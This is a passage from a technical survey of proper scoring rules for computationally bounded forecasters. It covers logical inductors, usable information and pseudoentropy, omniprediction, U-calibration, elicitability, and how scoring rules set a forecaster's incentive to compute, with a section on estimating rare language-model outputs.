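(Q − P)(y − P) = ½[(P − y)² − (Q − y)²] + ½(Q − P)²

which is at least half of the rival's advantage in Brier loss. With a price of 50 cents and a rival who says 70%, the trader buys a fifth of a share and makes 10 cents if the sentence is true, while the rival's Brier loss is lower by 0.16. So if an efficient rival's total Brier loss kept falling further below the reasoner's, a trader could copy the rival and make unlimited profits. (The bets would have to settle soon enough, and the rival could never fall far behind along the way, or the trader would risk too much money.)

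Kosoy's orthogonality condition similarly means that no efficient trader makes a noticeable average profit on a randomly drawn question, since buying S(x) shares at price P(x) makes a profit of (f(x) − P(x))S(x). For a logical inductor, the limit applies to total profit over an endless sequence of days, and the definition doesn't require specifying how the questions arise.

This guarantee is general but very weak at any particular time. Someone could replace a logical inductor's prices with nonsense for the first million days, and the result would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a finite profit in a million days. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and that its convergence bounds are poor. Kosoy's definition also places no constraint on any finite set of sizes. A scoring rule by itself is more useful here,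 since it can rank two forecasters on a hundred questions.

### How random does a string look?

A bounded forecaster's uncertainty also measures randomness. Earlier sections defined the entropy of a rule, H(p), as the expected loss of an honest forecast. The analogous quantity for a limited set of predictors is the lowest average loss that any of them can achieve.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu et al., 2020) uses the log score. It starts from a set V of predictors the agent can use. The *V-entropy* of Y given X is the lowest average log loss, in bits, that any predictor in V achieves when forecasting Y from X. The *usable information* in X about Y is the reduction in V-entropy from seeing X. If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary Shannon information.

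For a limited V, usable information and Shannon information can be very different. In Kosoy's example, F(x) and y together contain one full bit of Shannon information about the hard-core bit, but an efficient predictor can use almost none of it. Revealing x makes the whole bit usable. Similarly, *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that decrypting a message raises its usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that such gains are consistent with the standard theorem that processing data can't add Shannon information, because processing only makes existing information easier to use.

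Usable information describes the best predictor in the set, which may not be the one in use. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) gives an example of two systems with the same bit of usable information, where one always classifies correctly and the other is wrong half the time.

The amount of information also depends on the log score. In the earlier example with four kinds of question, separating the two rarest kinds of event gives more information than separating the other two under log loss, but less under Brier loss.

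The choice of loss matters even more for strings with many possible values. Suppose one website's users choose "123456" half the time and otherwise pick one of 1,024 other passwords at random. On a second site, users pick at random from a fixed set of 16 passwords.

| Loss | Matching entropy | First site | Second site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log | Shannon entropy | 6 bits | 4 bits |
| Brier | Collision entropy | 2 bits | 4 bits |
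| 1 for a wrong guess, 0 for a right one | Min-entropy | 1 bit | 4 bits |

*Collision entropy* measures how unlikely two users are to have the same password, and *min-entropy* measures how unlikely an attacker's best single guess is to succeed. The first site's passwords are more random by log loss but much less random by these two measures, so an attacker with one guess would prefer the first site.

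Cryptographers need versions of these measures for observers with limited computing time. A string has high *pseudoentropy* if no efficient algorithm can tell it apart from a string with high entropy. Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Luby introduced this idea to build pseudorandom generators from one-way functions. Vadhan and Zheng later connected it to forecasting for strings short enough that an efficient algorithm can list all their possible values. They proved that, up to negligible terms, such a string has k bits more pseudoentropy than entropy exactly when every efficient forecaster's expected log loss is at least k bits above a perfect forecaster's. For example, the hard-core bit has no entropy once F(x) and y are known, but efficient algorithms can't tell it apart from a random bit, so their best forecast is 1/2, which has a regret of one bit.

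*Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (Hu and Vadhan, 2025) extends this to a general family of losses. Each convex function gives an entropy and a matching divergence, as each expected-loss curve did earlier, and the theorem covers all the entropies in the table. The apparent extra randomness always equals the regret of the best efficient forecaster under the matching loss. A single efficient forecaster is close to the best for every loss in the family, and sampling from its forecasts produces the most random string that an efficient observer can't tell from the real one. Changing the loss therefore changes how random the real string looks, but an observer would still mistake the same simulated string for it.

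An earlier proof in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan, 2023) used a condition from research on algorithmic fairness, which requires the forecasts to be calibrated within every group that an efficient test can pick out. The computation needed to meet this condition grows exponentially with the number of possible strings. Hu and Vadhan show that two weaker conditions are enough. One is essentially Kosoy's orthogonality, with tests that see only the question, and the other is a limited form of calibration with one requirement for each loss. For the losses in the table, the computation needed then grows only polynomially with the number of strings.

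Hu and Vadhan acknowledge that the forecaster is the best only against rivals and tests up to some chosen size, and that it has to be larger than those rivals and tests. Allowing larger rivals means building a new, larger forecaster.

### Events too rare for the Brier score

Small enough errors don't count under any of these definitions, which is a problem when the events of interest are extremely rare. If the answer is yes for a negligible share of questions, always saying 0% is an optimal estimator in Kosoy's sense. Someone worried about a catastrophic failure that happens once in a billion uses might reasonably want a more accurate estimate than 0%.

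Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, faced this problem when they compared low-compute ways to estimate how often a model produces a particular output. They fed random text to three small language models with one, two and four layers. For each of eight kinds of text, they chose 256 output tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model produced with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They measured these probabilities by running the model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, too few to expect even one occurrence of a given token.

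They graded the estimates with the *Itakura-Saito loss*, which comes from speech processing. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

This is the divergence of a proper rule with a weight of 1/t², which grows much faster near zero than the log score's weight. The difference is enormous at these probabilities:

| Estimate | True probability | Squared error | Log divergence | Itakura-Saito |
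| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten times too high | 10⁻⁵ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.40 |
| Ten times too high | 10⁻⁹ | 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.40 |
| Ten times too low | 10⁻⁵ | 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.70 |
| Ten times too low | 10⁻⁹ | 8.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.70 |

An average squared error would depend almost entirely on the most common tokens in the test. The Itakura-Saito loss depends only on the ratio p/q, so it treats a tenfold error the same however rare the token is. It also penalises underestimates more than overestimates, while the other two losses do the opposite.

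A simpler option is the squared difference between the logarithms of p and q, but this isn't proper. Someone who thinks a probability is equally likely to be 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹ should say about 5 × 10⁻⁶, the average of the two. Under this rule, they get the best expected score by saying 10⁻⁷, which is fifty times too low.

The best methods in the experiment used *importance sampling*, which searches for inputs that make the output more likely, then corrects for this search. The next best was Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), which splits the model's internal activity into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent, turning n samples into n² artificial ones. The results were similar with squared error in the logarithms.

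But the Itakura-Saito loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, and many of the methods often estimated zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve before scoring them. Fitting that curve requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) removes the need for the curve by changing the weight function to (t + ε)^(−α), where ε is tiny, so the loss is finite even for an estimate of zero. With ε = 0, α = 2 gives the Itakura-Saito loss, α = 0 gives squared error, and α = 1.5 penalizes an estimate that is ten times too high exactly as much as one that is ten times too low.

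Parulekar and Liu reused Wu and Hilton's test and added a new method, which breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, if half of the remaining samples pass each of 30 stages, the chance of passing them all is about one in a billion. With α = 1.5, the new method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model, but with α = 2, QLD beat the new method. QLD tends to overestimate, which adds little to a loss that mostly penalizes underestimates. They conclude that someone looking for catastrophic failures may prefer QLD, while someone who can't tolerate many false alarms may prefer the new method.

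The small number ε makes the loss for an estimate of zero finite, but that loss can still be very large. With α = 2 and the value of ε used in the experiment, an estimate of zero loses about 3,000 when the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and about 30 million when it is 10⁻⁵, compared with 6.7 for an estimate that is ten times too low. The score of a method that ever estimates zero therefore depends mostly on ε, although Parulekar and Liu report that the rankings stayed the same when they varied ε over four orders of magnitude.

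The true probabilities are uncertain too. An event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ happens about four times in 4.3 billion trials, so its measured probability has a relative standard error of about 48%. For the rarest outputs, the loss measures this noise as well as the quality of the estimate.

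## Can one predictor be good by every rule at once?

A national weather service can't pick one scoring rule that suits all its users, because different users need different rules. It wouldn't have to choose if a single predictor did about as well as any rival under all of them. Gopalan and colleagues called such a predictor an *omnipredictor* in *Omnipredictors* (2021). Given a benchmark class of rivals and a family of losses, a predictor is an omnipredictor with error ε if, for every loss in the family, its average loss is at most ε above that of the best rival for that loss. The same predictor must meet this bound for every loss, even though the best rival may differ from one loss to the next.

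The family can include losses that aren't proper. Each user then treats the forecast as true and takes the best action under their own loss, so someone graded by absolute error would respond to a forecast of 70% by reporting 100%. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, point out that any loss combined with this conversion behaves like a proper rule, so it is enough to study proper rules.

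The true probability is always an omnipredictor, but a bounded forecaster usually can't compute it. A predictor that takes less computation may also be an omnipredictor, and it needn't belong to the benchmark class. In the earlier example with four kinds of question, predictor A was better under the Brier score and B under the log score, so neither can match the other under both. But someone who sees both forecasts can tell all four kinds apart and report the true probabilities.

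### The identity behind the guarantees

Let ℓ(q, y) be the loss from a forecast q when the outcome is y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Let Δ(q) = ℓ(q, 1) − ℓ(q, 0), how much worse the forecast scores if the event happens than if it doesn't.

Suppose a forecaster says P and a rival says f. If the event really had probability P, the forecaster would expect to beat the rival by the divergence D(P, f). The actual outcome differs from P by y − P, and this changes the gap between the two losses in proportion to Δ(P) − Δ(f). Therefore

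ℓ(P, y) − ℓ(f, y) = b(P, f)(y − P) − D(P, f), where b(P, f) = Δ(P) − Δ(f)

For a proper rule the divergence is never negative, which leaves

ℓ(P, y) − ℓ(f, y) ≤ b(P, f)(y − P)

The function b is called a *test function*. If the average of b(P, f)(y − P) is at most ε, the rival can't beat the forecaster by more than ε on average. A forecaster that passes this test for every rival and every rule in the family is therefore an omnipredictor.

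| Rule | Test function b(P, f) |
| --- | --- |
| Brier | 2(f − P) |
| Log | Log odds of f minus log odds of P |
| Threshold loss | 1 if only the rival's forecast leads the user to act, −1 if only the forecaster's does, 0 otherwise |

The Brier version is twice the formula for the trader's profit in the last section. For the threshold version, suppose the forecaster says 40% on a hundred days when the rival says 60%, and a user acts whenever the forecast is above 50%, losing 0.5 for each wrong decision. If it rains on 40 of those days, the forecaster's errors add up to zero, and the user loses 20 by following the forecaster and 30 by following the rival. If it rains on 55, the errors add up to 15. The divergence offsets only 10 of this, so the user loses 5 more by following the forecaster than by following the rival (27.5 against 22.5).

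### When the choice of rule stops mattering

The identity explains why Kosoy's optimal estimators, which minimise the Brier score among efficient algorithms, also do well under other rules. Their errors pass every efficient test. If a rule's losses lie between 0 and 1, b lies between −2 and 2, and an efficient algorithm can usually compute b from the two forecasts. When it can, the estimator's average loss under that rule is at most 2√ε above that of any other efficient algorithm, where ε is the most by which the estimator's average Brier score can exceed the other algorithm's.

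This works because an efficient algorithm followed by efficient post-processing is still an efficient algorithm. Any correction for a failed test therefore stays within the class of efficient algorithms, so minimising the Brier score over that class removes every error whose correction would improve the score under another rule.

A narrow class doesn't allow such corrections. A straight line plus a correction usually isn't a straight line, so the best line under the Brier score can still fail the tests that matter for other rules. Predictor A fails its tests against B under both the Brier and log scores. Under the Brier score, the test averages 0.0025, less than the average divergence of 0.0031, so A still scores better than B. Under the log score, the test averages 0.059, more than the average divergence of 0.046, so A scores worse.

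Some useful classes lie between these extremes. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) notes that isotonic regression, the method used earlier to turn a spam filter's scores into probabilities, is an omnipredictor for the class of increasing curves.

The log score needs extra care because its test function is unbounded. If the forecaster gives 50% and the rival gives one in a million, b is about −14, and it falls toward minus infinity as the rival's forecast goes to zero. Even a tiny undetected error could therefore matter a great deal. The usual remedy is to *clip* probabilities, which means moving any forecast below δ up to δ and any forecast above 1 − δ down to 1 − δ.

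Clipping adds very little to the log loss. If a rival correctly gives an event no chance, clipping its forecast to δ adds only −ln(1 − δ). With a thousand forecasts and δ = 1/2002, clipping adds at most 0.5 in total, and no single log loss can exceed about 7.6. But clipped forecasts are useless to someone who needs to distinguish a chance of 10⁻⁵ from one of 10⁻⁹.

### Less than full calibration

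The test function has one part, Δ(P), that depends only on the forecaster's report and another, Δ(f), that depends only on the rival's. A forecaster can therefore satisfy two separate conditions: its errors y − P average to zero when weighted by Δ(P), and also when weighted by Δ(f). The second condition is a form of *multiaccuracy*, which requires errors to be uncorrelated with every function in some class.

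Okoroafor and colleagues call the first condition *proper calibration* and show that it is weaker than ordinary calibration. The slope of Δ(q) is −w(q), where w is the rule's weight function, so Δ never rises as the forecast rises. Proper calibration therefore holds if, for each threshold, the errors on all forecasts below it roughly cancel and so do the errors on all forecasts above it. Ordinary calibration requires the errors to cancel separately for each forecast value.

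For example, suppose a forecaster uses a hundred different probabilities equally often. The event happens five percentage points more often than forecast when the forecast is the lowest of these, five points less often when it is the next lowest, and the errors keep alternating. The expected calibration error, or average gap between forecast and frequency, is 0.05. But the errors below any threshold cancel in pairs, leaving at most one, which contributes 0.0005 to the average over all forecasts.

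Some weaker forms of calibration don't guarantee good decisions. Hartline and colleagues describe a forecaster who gives a 50.01% chance of rain on every dry day and 49.99% on every rainy day, where dry and rainy days are equally common. These forecasts are within 0.01 percentage points of the calibrated forecast of 50%, so measures that are insensitive to tiny changes in the forecasts give them an almost perfect score. But someone who carries an umbrella when the forecast is above 50% is wrong every day. Proper calibration rules this forecaster out because it doesn't let the errors on either side of 50% cancel.

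The remedy is to add random noise of about one percentage point to the forecasts. They then fall on either side of 50% almost by chance, so the user is wrong only about half the time, as with a constant forecast of 50%. Hartline and colleagues prove that if forecasts are within ε of calibrated ones on average, suitable noise reduces the loss from trusting them to order √ε, and that no post-processing can guarantee a better order. In a comparison with calibrated predictors, *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) obtains an error of the same order under every bounded proper rule.

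### Merging several forecasters' advice

Suppose a forecaster makes T forecasts in a row, sees the rivals' forecasts each time, and knows nothing about how the outcomes arise. Regret is now the forecaster's total loss minus the best rival's. How fast it grows with T depends largely on whether the loss is *mixable*.

A loss is mixable with constant β if, for any weighted collection of forecasts, there is a single forecast p such that, for both outcomes y,

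e^(−βℓ(p, y)) ≥ weighted average of e^(−βℓ(f, y))

For the log score with β = 1, e^(−ℓ) is the probability that a forecast gave to the outcome, so the ordinary weighted average of the forecasts satisfies this condition exactly. A forecaster who starts with equal weights on N rivals and updates them by Bayes' rule gives the whole sequence of outcomes at least 1/N of the probability that the best rival gave it. Their regret is therefore at most ln N, however long the sequence is. In general, the regret can be kept to at most (ln N)/β.

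Chernov and Vovk (2009), in *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice*, show that a forecaster can get nearly the same guarantee under several mixable proper rules at once as under one alone. With M rules and N rivals, the regret under each rule is at most ln(MN)/β, where β is 1 for the log score and 2 for the Brier score. Against ten rivals, a forecaster using both scores can keep log regret below 3.0 and Brier regret below 1.5. If the forecaster used only one score, the bound would be about 2.3 for log or 1.2 for Brier.

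Their method is called *defensive forecasting*. For every pair of a rival and a rule, the forecaster keeps a balance equal to e^(β × regret so far), which starts at 1. If the event had probability P, a forecaster who said P would expect none of the balances to grow, so no P can make the average balance rise under both outcomes. If saying 0% or 100% would keep the average from rising whatever happens, the forecaster says that. Otherwise, the average would rise if the forecaster said 0% and the event happened, and it would also rise if the forecaster said 100% and the event didn't happen. Some P in between makes both outcomes change the average equally, so neither can raise it, and the forecaster says that P. The average then never exceeds 1, so no single balance can exceed MN, which gives the bound.

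### Infinitely many rules

*Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (Liu, Luo and Ratliff, 2026) studies infinite families of rules. When the family contains all bounded proper rules, every forecaster has an expected regret of at least T/12 on some sequence under some rule, even with only two rivals. No forecaster can therefore guarantee that its average regret per forecast will approach zero as the number of forecasts, T, grows.

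In the argument, the forecaster sees a number x each day before a fair coin decides whether it rains. One rival forecasts x and the other forecasts x + 1/4. On the first day, x is the midpoint of the interval from 1/3 to 5/12. The interval then shrinks to its lower half after a rainy day or its upper half after a dry one, and the next x is the midpoint of what remains. At the end, some number v in the remaining interval has been below x on every rainy day and above it on every dry one. Someone with a decision threshold of v would have made no mistakes by following the first rival, and someone with a threshold of v + 1/4 would have made none by following the second.

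No forecaster can serve both of these people well. A forecast of 50% or more makes the first person act, which loses at least 1/3 if the day is dry. A lower forecast stops the second person from acting, which loses at least 1/3 if it rains. Because the coin is fair, any forecast gives one of them an expected loss of at least 1/6 a day, which is at least 1/12 averaged over both people. Over T days, at least one of them therefore has an expected loss of T/12 or more, while the rival who suits that person loses nothing.

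The result is less discouraging than it sounds. The interval halves every day, so after 50 days the argument depends on about the seventeenth decimal place of the forecasts. If the rivals can use only a fixed list of probabilities, such as whole percentages, the method of Okoroafor and colleagues keeps regret to order √T. The argument also needs thresholds that match the coin tosses, and only a family containing every possible threshold is sure to include them.

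Mixable rules can't put a lump of weight on one threshold. Liu and colleagues show that a proper rule with weight function w is mixable with constant β exactly when

w(t) ≤ 1/(βt(1 − t))

at essentially every threshold t. The log score reaches this limit everywhere with β = 1. The spherical score has β = √2. Boosting loss and the Itakura-Saito loss aren't mixable, because their weights grow too fast near zero.

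Liu and colleagues give an algorithm for the family of all mixable proper rules whose regret against N rivals is of order T^(1/3)(ln N)^(2/3)/β, up to factors of log T. It builds on *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026), which turns ordinary learning algorithms into omnipredictors. The algorithm gives a weight to every pair of a rival and a threshold, increases the weights of pairs whose tests the forecaster has been failing, and chooses a forecast at which the weighted tests cancel.

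The improvement on √T comes from keeping the divergence term in the identity. Let η be how fast the weights change. Earlier analyses drop the divergence and bound the regret by roughly 1/η + ηT, which is lowest at order √T. But when a threshold t lies between the two forecasts, random outcomes add about η to the bound at t, and the divergence subtracts |t − P|. Only thresholds within η of P then make a net addition, so the amount added per round falls to order η². The bound becomes 1/η + η²T, which is lowest when η is about T^(−1/3).

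No algorithm can improve on a regret of T^(1/3) by more than log factors, even with two rivals and only *Lipschitz* proper rules, whose losses change by at most L times the change in the forecast. The proof divides the T rounds into about T^(1/3) phases. In each phase the event has a different chance near 50%, and one rival always forecasts slightly above that chance and the other slightly below. By luck, the event happens more often than expected in some phases and less often in others. A rule chosen afterwards can put extra weight around the chances from the phases that ran high, which favours the first rival, or from those that ran low, which favours the second. The proof can't use more phases because their ranges of probability would overlap. It guarantees a regret of only about 0.1L after a million rounds, so it is more useful for showing how regret grows than how large it is.

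| Rules to satisfy at once | Growth of regret | Effect of 1,000 times as many rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brier and log | Constant | No increase |
| All mixable proper rules | T^(1/3) | 10 times |
| A finite list of bounded losses | √T | 32 times |
| All bounded proper rules | T | 1,000 times |

Liu and colleagues also combine the first three rows of the table in one algorithm. A forecaster can therefore have constant regret under the Brier and log scores and still protect users of other mixable rules, although more slowly.

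### Forecasting without side information

Much better guarantees are possible when the forecaster sees only past outcomes and each rival gives the same probability every day. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) studies this case. The base rate is the best constant forecast under every proper rule, so the paper defines *U-calibration error* as the forecaster's largest regret against the base rate under any bounded proper rule.

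A good Brier score doesn't guarantee a low U-calibration error. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. A forecaster says 100% on ten of the rainy days and 10% on all other days. Their average Brier score is 0.169, better than the 0.21 from always saying 30%. But someone who follows these forecasts and acts only when the chance of rain is above 12% doesn't act on the other 20 rainy days, and loses 17.6 in total. If they had followed the constant forecast, they would have acted every day and lost only 8.4.

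The obvious method, *Follow-the-Leader*, forecasts the frequency of rain so far. *Calibeating for general proper losses* (2026) notes that its regret grows only like log T under Lipschitz rules but in proportion to T under some others. Suppose it rains on every odd day. From the second day on, the forecast is above 50% before each dry day and exactly 50% before each rainy one. Someone who prepares for rain only when the forecast is above 50% is then wrong every day and loses twice as much as someone who never prepares.

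Randomising the forecasts solves this, because nobody can arrange the outcomes in advance to keep a random forecast on the wrong side of a threshold. Kleinberg and colleagues give a randomised algorithm with an expected U-calibration error of order √T. No algorithm can achieve a better order, because an error of order √T is unavoidable even for some single scoring rules.

*Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (2026) shows that earlier algorithms of this kind have regret of order √T even under smooth rules such as the Brier score, for which log T is possible. It gives an algorithm that achieves log T for smooth rules and nearly √T for all bounded proper rules. *Dirichlet Follow-the-Leader Closes the Gap in Simultaneous Multiclass U-Calibration* (2026) improves the second bound to 4√(KT), where K is the number of possible outcomes. This bound applies to the expected regret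 under each rule separately, but not to the regret if someone picks the worst rule after seeing the random forecasts.

With side information, two rivals are enough to raise the best possible rate from √T to T for all bounded proper rules, and from log T to about T^(1/3) for Lipschitz proper rules. Constant rivals are easier to compete with because each user who follows one takes the same action every day, so even a threshold chosen after the outcomes are known cannot make those actions match an arbitrary sequence of outcomes.

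Calibration guarantees a low U-calibration error, but it is slower to achieve. Hartline and colleagues cite a result that, in the worst case, total calibration error must grow at least about as fast as T^0.54. Calibration also isn't necessary. A forecaster who says 75% on every rainy day and 25% on every dry day isn't calibrated. But if half the days are rainy, each forecast lies between the base rate of 50% and the truth, so the forecaster does at least as well under every proper rule as someone who always says 50%.

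### Beating a forecaster by their calibration error

The base rate is a weak benchmark, and a forecaster may want to improve on another forecaster instead. Foster and Hart use *calibeating* to mean matching a reference forecaster's refinement term, which is the Brier score that forecaster would have had after correcting their calibration. The refinement term is zero for the forecaster who says 75% and 25%. Someone who sees these forecasts can calibeat them by reporting how often it has rained so far after each of the two values, which soon means saying 100% and 0%.

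Foster and Hart ask whether such guarantees carry over from the Brier score to every bounded proper rule. For calibration they do. Under any such rule, the calibration term is at most a constant times the square root of the Brier calibration term, and under a Lipschitz rule it is at most a constant times the Brier term itself. Every calibrated procedure is therefore calibrated under all bounded proper rules. (Foster and Hart call this "proper-calibration", but it is stronger than the condition that Okoroafor and colleagues give the same name.)

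A forecaster that calibeats another under one scoring rule may not do so under a different rule. In Foster and Hart's ten-period example, two forecasters are both calibrated. The first says 20% five times and 80% five times, and the second says 50% six times, 100% twice and 0% twice. The second calibeats the first under the Brier score, where it gets 0.15 against 0.16 and lower scores are better. Under the spherical score, also with lower scores better, it does slightly worse, with 0.1757 against 0.1754.

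The two forecasters differ only in how they group the periods, so the solution is to group the periods by both forecasts together and calibeat that finer grouping. Splitting a group never raises the refinement term under any proper rule, so the result matches the reference forecaster's refinement under all bounded proper rules. Reporting the frequency so far in each of the reference forecaster's groups works for every Lipschitz proper rule but not for all bounded ones, because it has the same weakness near thresholds as Follow-the-Leader.

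### How much data does it take?

The impossibility result for all bounded proper rules depends on a sequence designed to cause trouble. If the questions are independent draws from one population, past questions are typical of future ones and the problem disappears. Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, compare how much data different goals then require. The benchmark class needs a limited *VC dimension*, d, a measure of how many different patterns its members can fit. Leaving out logarithmic factors, these are the rates for n examples:

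| Goal | Error | Data needed to halve the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compete under one rule | √(d/n) | 4 times as much |
| Compete under all bounded proper rules | √(d/n) | 4 times as much |
| Low expected calibration error plus multiaccuracy | n^(−2/5) at best | 5.7 times as much |
| Guarantee of a 2023 omniprediction method | n^(−1/10) | 1,024 times as much |
| Learn the true probability from ten inputs | n^(−1/12) at best | 4,096 times as much |

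Competing under every bounded proper rule therefore takes hardly more data than competing under one. The last row covers a benchmark class with no limit, for which Gibbs and Tibshirani show that omniprediction amounts to learning the true probability. This takes enormous amounts of data unless that probability has a simple form.

The third row is slower because its two requirements conflict. A learner needs many examples with a forecast of exactly 70% to check that the event happens 70% of the time after that forecast, so it should use only a few different forecasts. But multiaccuracy requires the forecasts to vary enough to follow the patterns in the data.

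The near-optimal method of Okoroafor and colleagues produces a complicated predictor that randomises its forecasts. Gibbs and Tibshirani match its rate without randomising, using the fact that every proper rule is a mixture of threshold losses. On simulated data and a sales-forecasting dataset, both kinds of method had similar errors, while methods that aim for calibration and multiaccuracy did worse. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) also constructs omnipredictors that don't randomise, using multiaccuracy and calibration tests at thresholds.

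### Good scores with a biased average

Researchers first developed multiaccuracy and a stronger condition, *multicalibration*, to treat groups of people fairly. Multicalibration requires forecasts to be calibrated within every group in some collection. Most algorithms for omniprediction rely on some version of these conditions. In *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction*, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) prove that an omnipredictor needn't satisfy any of them. Its average forecast can be 25 percentage points away from the event's overall frequency.

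Their argument starts from the fact that moving a forecast towards the truth never worsens its expected score under a proper rule. Suppose it rains on half the days, in a pattern too complicated for any rival to detect. A constant forecast of 50% is then about as good as any rival under every proper rule. Another forecaster can see the pattern, and forecasts 100% on rainy days but only 50% on dry ones. These forecasts never have a worse expected score than a constant 50%, so this forecaster is also an omnipredictor. But the forecasts average 75%, and it rains on only half the days.

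An omnipredictor can therefore overstate the risk for a whole group of people and still give every user a better score than any rival predictor would. Someone who needs the forecasts to be unbiased within each group has to require that separately.

Casacuberta and colleagues also study *loss outcome indistinguishability*, a stronger condition that does rule out such bias. It requires the forecaster's advantage over each rival to stay about the same when outcomes simulated from the forecaster's own probabilities replace the real ones. The forecaster in the example fails this condition. Their advantage in average Brier score over a rival who always says 60% is 0.135 on real outcomes but only 0.085 on simulated ones, because their forecasts imply rain on 75% of days. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the condition is equivalent to multiaccuracy combined with a form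 of calibration. Proper rules need only the weaker kind of calibration that Okoroafor and colleagues defined. This avoids the slow rate in the third row of the table, which applies only when the learner must also have a low expected calibration error.

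## What can a scoring rule get a bounded agent to compute and report?

The guarantees in the last section cover the quality of a forecast but not the work needed to produce it. An agent that has to do its own computing will do more only if it expects its score to improve enough to justify the effort. This applies to agents such as a consultant paid by results, a weather service with limited computer time or a language model trained to earn a reward. The choice of scoring rule affects how much work such an agent does. For some quantities, though, no rule makes an honest answer optimal, even if computing the answer takes no effort.

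### Quantities that no score can elicit

Working out a whole probability distribution takes effort, so people often ask for a summary instead. A quantity is *elicitable* if some scoring rule makes its true value the only report that minimises expected loss. The mean is elicitable because it alone minimises expected squared error. Quantiles are elicitable too. Suppose an engineer wants to know the river level that has a 10% chance of being exceeded. The engineer can give the forecaster 9 penalty points for every centimetre the river ends up above the report, and 1 for every centimetre it ends up below. Raising the report by a centimetre then removes 9 points if the river is higher and adds 1 if it is lower, so raising it reduces the expected penalty as long as the chance of a higher river is above 10%.

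The variance is not elicitable. Someone certain that a quantity will be 0 should report a variance of zero, and so should someone certain that it will be 10. If a score elicited the variance, zero would be the best report in both cases. Zero would then also be the best report for someone who thinks 0 and 10 are equally likely, even though the variance is 25, because their expected loss for any report is the average of the other two people's losses for that report.

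By the same argument, if an elicitable quantity has the same value under two distributions, it must also have that value under every mixture of them. Hu and Kash credit the result about the variance to Osband (1985) and add that skewness and kurtosis can't be elicited directly either.

The usual solution is to ask for two elicitable quantities and combine them. In the example, a forecaster who honestly reports the mean, 5, and the mean of the square, 50, has revealed the variance, which is 50 − 5² = 25.

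This is less reliable when the forecaster's model is too simple. Suppose the forecaster can only use Poisson distributions, whose mean and variance are always equal. If the payer scores only the mean, the best-fitting distribution has a variance of 5. If the payer scores only the mean of the square, it has a variance of about 6.6, which is closer to the true variance of 25 but still far from it. Scoring both gives a variance between those two, so the payer does best here by ignoring the mean. Hu and Kash found in simulations that the most accurate estimate often came from giving one of the two scores no weight.

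### When to stop computing

Suppose an agent believes p, and one more step of computing will move its belief to some new value. If the agent uses its information correctly, the new value must average p, or the agent would already have changed its mind. The step reduces its expected loss from H(p) to the average of H at the new belief. For small movements, this saving is about

½ w(p) × (variance of the new belief)

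where w is the rule's weight function. For the Brier score, w is 2 and the saving is exactly the variance. An honest agent should stop when the saving from further work falls below its cost.

In the licence-plate example, the friend had checked for factors of 2, 3 and 5 and put the chance of a prime at about 24%. Testing another prime r has a 1/r chance of finding a factor, which would reduce the estimate to zero. Otherwise, the estimate rises from p to pr/(r − 1). The variance of the new estimate is p²/(r − 1), so dividing by 7 reduces the expected Brier loss by 0.0093. The reduction shrinks as r grows, reaching 0.0047 at 37. If each division adds a penalty of 0.005 to the loss, the friend should stop after 31, with an estimate of 41% if no factor has been found.

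A threshold loss at 50% wouldn't reward dividing by 7 on its own, since the estimate would be below 50% whatever the result. A rule can reward a step of computation only if it puts some weight on the range of probabilities over which that step might move the belief.

### Paying for simulations

In *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021) use a simple model to work out how much computing each scoring rule makes worthwhile. A coin has an unknown chance of landing heads, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The forecaster can toss it as often as they like, at a cost of c per toss. After k heads in n tosses, they estimate the chance of heads as (k + 1)/(n + 2). Somebody then tosses the coin once more and pays the forecaster for their prediction of that toss according to a scoring rule.

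The model resembles modern weather forecasting. Forecasters run a simulation of the atmosphere about 5 to 100 times from slightly different starting conditions, and the chance of rain is roughly the share of runs in which it rains. Each run is like a toss that takes computer time.

After n tosses, one more toss moves an estimate of p by about 1/n, and the variance of the new estimate is about p(1 − p)/n². The saving is therefore about p(1 − p)w(p)/(2n²), which falls below c when

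n ≈ √(p(1 − p)w(p)/(2c))

Paying four times as much only doubles the number of tosses. Since the typical error shrinks with the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many tosses and 16 times the payment. (Neyman and colleagues prove that planning several tosses ahead makes almost no difference to n when c is small.)

Averaging the typical error over all coins gives their *incentivization index*:

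∫ (x(1 − x)/w(x))^(1/4) dx, from x = 0 to x = 1

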